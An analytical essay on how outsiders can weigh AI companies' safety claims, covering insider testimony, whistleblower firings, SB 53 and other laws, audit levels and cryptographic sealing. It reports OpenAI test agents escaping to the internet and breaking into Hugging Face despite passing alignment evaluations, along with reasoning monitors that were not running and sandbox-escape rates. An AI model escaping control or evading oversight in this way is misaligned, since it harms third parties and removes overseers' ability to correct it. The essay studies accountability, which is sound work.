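David Robinson, who once led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made a broader criticism when he quit in October 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes his essay in The Atlantic, where he argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that the errors are becoming more dangerous as its models become more capable. He also praised his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices. His argument implies that, even if no one at OpenAI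 has lied, outsiders should worry about claims that a safeguard works when the company will find out only by using it.

Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 because he opposed a deal with the Pentagon. In October, he told the New York City Council that the deal had "no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying", according to Gioino (2026), *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*. He had sent Demis Hassabis, then head of the lab, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed the proposals to two policy executives, who Turner said did not finish evaluating them before Google signed. Turner's objection is about priorities, but he supported it with specific facts that Google could dispute.

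### Predictions of disaster

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that he said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. On October 5, Coxon told the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. At the same hearing, Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three.

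These predictions don't contradict Anthropic's rating of the misalignment risk from its models as "low", because the rating covers particular models, while Coxon and Turner were talking about where the whole industry is heading. Gioino reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk was, so they gave the council no competing estimate.

People who work at AI companies know more about today's models and probably have some advantage in predicting the next few. Their advantage is much smaller in predicting whether governments will act or whether future alignment methods will work. Coxon and Turner were both insiders, but their estimates differ a good deal.

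Coxon also told the council that AI writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". An evaluator with access to the companies' code reviews could check how often a person reads a change before it goes into use, and for how long.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the council about AI agents that OpenAI had been testing internally. The agents reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kokotajlo said that they had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" and that OpenAI took days to find out what they had done. If so, OpenAI's tests had falsely reassured it. But Kokotajlo left the company in 2024, so he was not a direct witness.

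He mainly argued that companies may sincerely believe they have solved a safety problem when they have only covered it with "duct tape that will fall off later".

### Two disputes over dismissals

Around the start of October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

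Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, when OpenAI let them examine its records of the break-in. He wrote that OpenAI blamed the way he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT staff to remove it.

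OpenAI replied that all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The two sides agree on some of the facts. Wang accepts that she had access to the inbox, and Balesni and Korbak accept that OpenAI objected to how they dealt with outsiders. They disagree about whether any of this was misconduct and whether it was the real reason OpenAI acted against them. It could have been both misconduct and a pretext, because a company can enforce a genuine rule against people it already found inconvenient. Somebody neutral would need to see the rules, the messages, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same things to settle the matter.

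OpenAI also said it agreed with the former employees' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers. Balesni fears that OpenAI will use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. Whether it does is a better test of OpenAI's commitment than either side's account of the firings, because outsiders will be able to see the outcome.

In June 2026 a former engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Kim says his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safety mechanisms Kim wanted for the company's chatbot, Grok, and fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on safety to company leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

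So far these are allegations in a claim for money, filed three days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public. They are slightly more believable because Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored those instructions, which is kinder to Musk than a simple attack on the company would be. That may also be good legal strategy, since it presents Kim as the employee who did what the owner wanted. If the case goes far enough, xAI may have to produce documents about what Kim proposed and when Ba decided to fire him.

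### How much to believe each witness

It helps to ask what each person could have seen and what might have biased them.

| Person | Main point | Kind of statement | First-hand knowledge | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | Altman misreported legal advice | Specific fact | Yes, except for what the lawyers told Altman | Runs a rival AI company |
| Campbell | Microsoft used GPT-4 in India before a safety review | Specific fact | Worked at OpenAI at the time | OpenAI disbanded her team |
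| McCauley and Toner | The board couldn't trust what Altman told it | Specific fact | Yes | Lost their seats after firing him |
| Adler | OpenAI hadn't shown that mental-health harms fell | Specific fact, challenged but not contradicted | Only of OpenAI's earlier work | Left before the events |
| Leike | Products came before safety | Priorities | Yes | Joined a competitor |
| Robinson | OpenAI relies on trial and error | Priorities | Yes | Argues for a policy |
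| Turner | Google accepted a military deal without limits | Priorities | Of his own proposals | Left in protest |
| Coxon | Humanity will probably lose control of AI | Future risk | Of current models only | His fears led him to quit |
| Kokotajlo | Companies may not notice misalignment | Future risk | Of OpenAI until 2024 | Relies on others for recent events |
| Balesni, Korbak and Wang | OpenAI fired them for safety work | Specific fact, disputed | Of what OpenAI told them, not its motives | In dispute with their employer |
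| Kim | xAI resisted safeguards and fired him | Specific fact and priorities, disputed | Yes | Seeks damages |

Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all questioned Altman's honesty, but their accounts are weaker evidence than four independent ones because they shared information. Murati had supplied some of the material for Sutskever's memos, and Sutskever had sent the memos to Toner and McCauley. The four accounts are still stronger evidence than one alone, since Toner and McCauley had their own reasons for doubt before they read the memos.

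An oath makes lying riskier if somebody could expose the lie. Kwon could contradict Murati's account of their conversation, so inventing it would have been a real risk for her. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes her statement that Altman was "not always" candid with her, but the oath adds much less to that opinion because nobody could easily prove it false. Toner's account is somewhat more credible because she had already said publicly in 2024 that she and the other directors who fired Altman could no longer believe him (Fortune, 2024), so she did not make it up for Musk's lawyers.

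Documents from the time are usually better evidence than memories, and Murati had sent Altman a list of complaints about his management in September 2022, long before anyone was suing him. But Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that after the board fired Altman, he and Murati exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours about his possible return, and that she was the first to sign the employees' letter supporting him. Toner complained that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow". This makes it harder to trust Murati's account of her own role, but it hardly affects what she said about Kwon, because she could think that Altman had misreported legal advice and still not want the company to collapse.

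Most people also know the testimony only through reporters, who make mistakes. Khaleej Times reported that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos", while Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that she meant Musk. Khaleej Times is probably right, because her 2022 complaints to Altman also mentioned "chaos and churn".

Nearly everyone at the trial had a personal or financial interest in it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. David Schizer, a law professor who criticised OpenAI for neglecting its own safety rules, was Musk's paid expert. On the other side, Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, and Altman risked losing his job. Musk's lawyers also questioned OpenAI's dealings with companies Altman has invested in, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

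Every source here has an interest, so readers can give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. Murati, who competes with OpenAI, said she had wanted Altman to stay. Campbell, whose evidence helped Musk, said that the model in India wasn't very risky and that his own company was worse.

### Agreements not to criticise

Former employees often own shares in the company they are criticising, so they may lose money if people believe them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. His refusal is evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the future.

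After the report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and the company released most former employees from the agreements. Anthropic had put similar terms in some severance agreements. McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company would not enforce those terms against people who raised safety concerns.

A secret agreement of this kind is worse for outsiders than a public one, because people who don't know that a former employee can't speak freely may take that person's silence as a sign that all is well instead of ignoring it.

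Companies still have ordinary confidentiality rules, and need some of them, but these rules affect what criticism reaches the public. A former employee can safely say that the company put safety second, but may get into trouble for publishing the message that shows it. Critics therefore often sound vaguer than they need to, and a company can then complain that they offer no evidence. Lawsuits partly get around this, because a court can make people answer specific questions and hand over documents. Without Musk's lawsuit, Murati would probably never have had to answer questions about Kwon under oath.

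### The people who say nothing

Most employees never criticise their company in public, and many who leave do so on good terms. This is some evidence in the company's favour, but its strength depends on how many people would know about a problem and how willing they would be to talk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider thinks a safety claim has a 30% chance of being false. If it is false, 20 employees know, and each has a 2% chance of saying so publicly, so there is about a 33% chance that at least one speaks. If nobody does, the outsider should lower the 30% only to about 22%. If fear of losing a job or shares cuts each employee's chance of speaking to 0.5%, silence should lower the 30% only to about 28%.

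Public support from employees can be hard to interpret. In November 2023, more than 750 OpenAI employees threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Altman. Many no doubt believed in him, but McCauley testified that the crisis coincided with an offer to buy employees' shares. Staff who wanted to sell had a reason to support whoever seemed most likely to save the deal.

Current employees who criticise their company are in some ways more persuasive than former ones. The employees who resign tend to be the most worried, so their views exaggerate how worried the average employee is. Coxon's senior colleague also had more to lose by agreeing with him than most former employees would have. So did the more than one thousand people at leading AI companies who signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for a way to slow development of the most advanced AI. Wang had coined the letter's term for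 this, "pacing".

The dismissals at OpenAI could discourage other employees from speaking out, even if the company had good reasons for them. Balesni, Korbak and Wang say their former colleagues are already more reluctant to speak. METR's reviews rely partly on private conversations with staff. An employee deciding how frank to be with METR will probably remember that Korbak lost his job after serving as its contact, and won't know whether OpenAI's explanation is true.

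## What does a false safety claim cost a company in law?

A legal penalty can make unverifiable claims more informative, because a company then risks more by lying than by telling the truth. In the earlier invented example, an announcement of success raised an outsider's confidence from 30% to only 39%. If fear of a penalty halved the company's false-announcement rate, the same announcement would raise it to 56%.

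California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, specifically targets what companies say about catastrophic risk from AI. Older laws on consumer deception and on selling shares also cover some safety claims, and so far breaking them looks more expensive than breaking SB 53.

### What California forbids

SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. It bans them from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban isn't limited to official documents, so it could cover a blog post or an interview. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they are following it.

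The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control. Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment risk is clearly the kind of statement the law is about. Altman's claim that OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's mental-health problems probably isn't, because those harms are spread over many separate conversations.

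The law excuses a company's false statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic's July count of three break-ins, which missed a fourth, is the kind of mistake this rule covers, provided the search behind it was reasonable.

The word "misleading" in SB 53 matters more than "false", because a statement can mislead while being literally true. In August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but left out its private doubts. Whether that breached SB 53 would depend on whether a remark about research speed counts as a statement about managing catastrophic risk, whether the omission was material, and whether the wording was reasonable. Nobody seems to have brought such a case, but company lawyers now have a reason to object to statements like Anthropic's.

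SB 53 also makes a false safety claim somewhat more likely to be exposed. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact these documents only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, though "trade secrets" could cover a great deal. The company must describe what sort of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the two versions years after publication.

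Some of the most relevant material is confidential. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risk from their own internal use of models, normally every three months, and outsiders never see them. An analysis by the California Legislature lists this among several late changes to the bill, which also added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

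A million dollars is very little for these companies. Even the smallest developer subject to the penalty takes in that much in less than 18 hours. The ban on false statements also covers frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a customer or rival who spots a false claim can't enforce the law directly.

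### What employees can report

The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard would help in disputes where the company cites a genuine rule that may also have been a pretext.

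But outside evaluators and journalists aren't on the list of people an employee may tell. If OpenAI did fire Korbak over how he communicated with METR, this part of SB 53 might not help him, although complaints he made inside the company could still be protected. It also doesn't obviously help the engineer suing xAI, who lost his job before the law took effect.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that retaliation carries a penalty of only $10,000 per violation. It is also unclear what happens after a report, because the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

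### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, which SB 53 obliged it to follow. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place.

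OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

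The case depends on two questions. One is whether OpenAI clarified its framework or changed it. If it made a material change, SB 53 required it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The other question is whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also advertises the model's ability to take on long-running tasks. A model can work for a long time under supervision without being very autonomous, but the advertised ability makes OpenAI's claim harder to accept on trust.

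OpenAI may have been right about the model. Its reply still shows how a company can benefit from writing its rules vaguely, because it also interprets them and runs the tests that decide whether they apply. The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty has been made public.

In September the Midas Project made an accusation that is easier to check, because anyone can look through OpenAI's system cards for the risk tiers it promised. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI said it would give each new model a tier from one to three in four risk categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for the three major releases since then, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

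OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that OpenAI's agents demonstrated in July. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its assessments and their results. This allegation looks like the stronger of the two.

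### The case California did bring

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The case centres on the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring. The attack revealed some evidence about those procedures. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's structure, quotes the company's admission that its monitors of models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". That admission is very damaging if OpenAI had promised constant oversight of such tests, but if it had only said that monitoring was important, it may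 have said nothing false.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. Whether the gap is deceptive depends on what OpenAI said the 27 were, since a list of only the most serious incidents would be shorter than a full one.

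*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesman said the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack.

The state wants court orders, repayment of improper profits and up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on how the court counts violations, and California courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a separate one. At that rate, 400 misled customers could cost up to $1 million, the largest single penalty under SB 53, and a million customers could cost up to $2.5 billion. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman under its own consumer law in June, and the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses them of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. PPC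 Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) puts the maximum penalty there at $10,000 per violation.

### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature. The agreed start date is January 1, 2027, so no company's claims have been tested under it yet. It will let the state's attorney general sue large developers for false statements or missing reports, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* contrasted that deadline with California's 15 days when both laws were still bills. New York is also setting up an office to oversee developers.

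The European Union asks companies to disclose more, but mostly in private. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their riskiest models, and the public may get a summary. Each report has to explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. This is close to what Reed and colleagues found missing from all three public reports they examined in 2025.

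The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include giving incorrect or misleading information in answer to a formal request. A company with revenue of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million for misleading the Commission this way. Companies therefore have a much stronger reason to be truthful when answering the Commission than when writing a blog post.

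### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, doesn't need a special AI statute to act against a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a claim can be unlawful because the company never had the evidence. This rule helps outsiders because even a claim they can't verify implies that the company has evidence, which the FTC can ask for.

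Inquiries into AI companies' cybersecurity were increasing by early October 2026, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Later that month, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

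A subpoena is a request for evidence, not a finding that anyone lied. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally seeks an order telling the company to stop, and breaking that order can cost more than $50,000 per violation.

### Why a securities filing is different

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, called an S-1. If the statement contains a materially false or misleading claim when it takes effect, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated properly.

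A false blog post can also be securities fraud, but investors then have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they relied on it. The sums in a registration case can be enormous. Suppose a company raises $10 billion and its shares fall by 20% when a false claim comes to light. Investors could claim up to $2 billion, which is 2,000 times the largest single penalty under SB 53. (The company would owe less if it could show that something else had caused part of the fall.)

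This may help explain why, within days in November 2026, Anthropic changed its S-1 from saying that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress to saying that it had met it. Lawyers dislike describing something in such documents as a possibility when it may already have happened. In 2021 an appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company for presenting security problems as a possibility when it had already found one, and the company later settled for $350 million. Nobody outside Anthropic knows why it amended the sentence. It might simply have finished its analysis, but it was under legal pressure to say more.

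Anthropic was also careful to base its statement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on its current models. The statement won't become false if the next models disappoint, because American law treats a sincere opinion as true even if it turns out to be mistaken. Investors would have to show that Anthropic didn't sincerely hold the opinion, or that it left out facts about the basis for the opinion that would have changed how a reader understood it. Congress has given companies extra protection for predictions but excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic would have to rely on the warnings in its filing and the general rules about opinions.

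An outsider should therefore believe that Anthropic expects rapid acceleration. The filing is weaker evidence that the acceleration will happen.

Securities law also encourages companies to make gloomy statements. Investors sue companies for leaving out risks but rarely for exaggerating them, so including a frightening passage in an S-1 carries little legal risk. The same amended filing warns that insurers may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The warning is informative, but it is partly legal self-protection and not a confession. A *reassuring* statement in an S-1 deserves more weight than the same statement in a blog post.

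### Vague claims and closed files

Most of these laws work best on specific statements about the past. If a company says it monitored every test and its logs show that it didn't, a court can find the claim false. A rating of "low" risk is much harder to prove false, because "low" could mean almost anything. Regulators would need internal documents showing that the company didn't believe its own rating or had no reasonable basis for it, so a cynical company could protect itself by not writing its doubts down.

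Regulators also have to obtain the documents. California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In the complaint, Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If Bonta's description is accurate, California got less from OpenAI by subpoena than METR got from Anthropic by agreement.

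### Saying less

Liability can also lead companies to say less. A comment quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. SB 53 partly prevents this by making large developers publish reports, but it can't make executives speak frankly in interviews.

Companies don't seem to have responded by publishing shorter reports, since OpenAI's September system card was still very long. The effect is easier to see in their promises. OpenAI's May framework, written to satisfy SB 53 and the European code, is weaker than its voluntary one, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI commits to working with third parties on evaluations in the voluntary framework, but in the legally binding one it "may solicit and obtain input". The voluntary framework also covers models that OpenAI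 uses internally, while the binding one mostly covers models it releases. This is roughly the result to expect from a law that punishes companies for breaking promises but lets them choose which promises to make.

Honest warnings can cause legal trouble too. On November 12 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own statements about danger, including Anthropic's remark about insurance and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The groups aren't accusing the companies of lying in those passages. They say the companies were right, and should stop. If such suits succeed, a company's lawyers may advise it to keep its next estimate private. (Tyler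 Whitmer, one of the groups' lawyers, also co-wrote the Not For Private Gain report, so these two sources aren't independent.)

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked for a tougher law in August, after opposing the original. A company that expects to be sued anyway may prefer clear rules to a jury's view of what counts as misleading, and rules that apply to everyone also cost its rivals money.

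### Who has paid

As of early December 2026, no frontier AI company appears to have paid a penalty for a false or misleading claim about catastrophic risk. SB 53 took effect only eleven months ago, and the California and Florida suits against OpenAI are still undecided.

The nearest precedent involves a much smaller company, Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas investigated the company and alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled without paying a fine, but agreed to explain how it defined and calculated any such figure in future. A similar requirement would be more useful to readers of a system card than a million-dollar penalty. If Anthropic had to explain its monitoring figure for Mythos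 5.1 in this way, readers would learn what the monitor counted and how much it was likely to miss.

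## Can a claim be checked without publishing the secret behind it?

Lawsuits uncover a company's secrets slowly, and usually after something has gone wrong. Ideally, a company could prove its claim at the start without revealing the secret. This is now technically possible for a few narrow claims, such as which model wrote a reply. Nobody can yet prove in this way that a model is safe, mostly because the claim is too vague.

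### An aim from 2020

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) criticized AI companies for publishing ethical principles without giving outsiders a good way to tell whether the companies followed them. It called on companies to make verifiable claims instead, meaning falsifiable statements that people could support or undermine with evidence. It compared AI with air travel, where passengers trust the laws and institutions behind an aircraft, not the manufacturer's publicity.

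Several of the group's ten recommendations describe things that now happen. Companies let outsiders attack their models, Anthropic has invited the public to break its filters, and California requires developers to report serious incidents.

A recommendation about computing power has made less progress. The group wanted at least one AI lab to measure in great detail how much computing power a single project used, and to report whether others could do the same. If OpenAI had published such records, nobody would have needed anonymous sources to find out how much computing power its Superalignment team received. Outsiders still lack this information. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, and computing records could help check that claim too.

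### Four levels of audit

Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI in 2020, also led the January 2026 proposal for auditing frontier AI companies. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as outsiders using deep, secure access to private information to verify a company's claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. They describe four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

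| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and written statements from the company | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Anything the company hides on purpose |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Samples of training logs, computing records, past incidents, internal safety documents and interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release rules | Secret training runs and problems outside the samples |
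| 3 (high) | Years | All models' internals, training data and authority to examine anything | The company did no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring equipment or collusion |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

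Outsiders would gain most from the step from level 1 to level 2. A level 1 auditor could rerun the sandbox test behind Anthropic's 3.1% figure for Mythos 5.2. A level 2 auditor could also look for signs that Anthropic had run other sandbox tests and reported only the best result. The auditor would also check that the audited model was the one customers were using.

Finding enough qualified auditors who don't depend on the companies they audit is harder than paying for the audits. The researchers want lead auditors to hold no shares in those companies, and they would prefer a system in which companies neither choose nor pay their own auditors. They estimate, very loosely, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend about 0.2% of its revenue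 on a $1 million audit.

They also sensibly recommend that an auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without giving an adequate reason. This is the unravelling argument again, and it works better for an auditor than for the public, because an auditor can find out which records ought to exist.

An audit can go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about two months after Mythos 5.1, so an audit of the older model might have finished just as the newer one replaced it. The researchers therefore want every audit to state its assumptions and to expire when they stop being true.

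In January they thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of 2026. Companies have moved toward it. METR's November assessment of Anthropic involved much of the access that level 2 requires, though it covered only one question and Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. He thinks OpenAI chose well but has not kept Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but it has not, since METR is one of the four.

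### Sealing a prediction

Some checks need much less trust in an auditor. The simplest is a sealed prediction, which uses a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. Anyone with the text can quickly compute the code, but it is practically impossible to recover the text from the code or to find another text with the same code. Even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different code. With the common method SHA-256, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" gives a code beginning d7a8fbb3, and adding a full stop gives one beginning ef537f25.

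Suppose that on March 1 a company writes: "An outside tester will run 400 sandbox scenarios. We will call our training a success if the model escapes in fewer than 5%." It adds a long random string, publishes the code for the whole text, and gives the model to the tester. In June the tester reports escapes in 8% of scenarios. The company then publishes its text and the random string, and anyone can compute the code and see that it matches the one from March. The company might now wish that it had written "fewer than 10%", but that text would give a different code. (Without the random string, a rival could guess the prediction by computing codes for 1%, 2%, 3% and so on until one matched.)

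A company that fears publishing its danger threshold would give attackers ideas, or help developers train for the test, could seal the threshold before testing and reveal it later. This could fix one of the worst faults of the 2025 model reports, which didn't state what result would have counted against their conclusions.

But a company can seal as many predictions as it likes. It could seal ten plans in March, with thresholds from 1% to 10%, and in June reveal only the one that says "fewer than 9%". That plan does date from March, so a reader who didn't know about the other nine would think the company had predicted well. To prevent this, the company could list its seals in a numbered public register and promise to open them all by a certain date. Readers could then assume the worst about any that stayed closed. The company could still leave a plan off the register.

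A seal also shows only that a text existed by a certain date, not that the company wrote it before running the test. A company could run its scenarios in February, see a result of 4%, and seal a "prediction" of under 5% in March. Sealing therefore works best when someone else produces the result later.

Companies can use the same method to seal records. Suppose a company publishes a code for each of its 400 transcripts, and an auditor then picks 20 at random to read. The company can't rewrite those 20 without changing their codes. If it had falsified 10% of the transcripts before publishing the codes, the auditor would have about an 88% chance of picking at least one false transcript, but would still have to recognise it as false. Sealing wouldn't have caught Anthropic's mistake in July, when it missed the fourth break-in, because Anthropic would have sealed the same incomplete set of transcripts.

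### Testing a model without seeing it

A company doesn't want an evaluator to copy its model's weights, and an evaluator doesn't want the company to see the test questions and train on them. Secure computing can protect both the weights and the questions by running the test on a machine that neither side can look inside.

The company and the evaluator first agree on the program that will run the test. The machine's hardware then signs a certificate stating which program it is running. Once both sides have checked the certificate, the company sends its weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted. Only the program inside the machine can decrypt them. It runs the test and releases whatever the two sides agreed on, such as a score.

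In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) explains how outsiders can check such certificates in a related use, services that keep customers' prompts private. The provider publishes its source code and a fingerprint of the finished program, and an auditor checks that the certificate matches that fingerprint. Public logs of old certificates let the auditor check later what was running on a given day.

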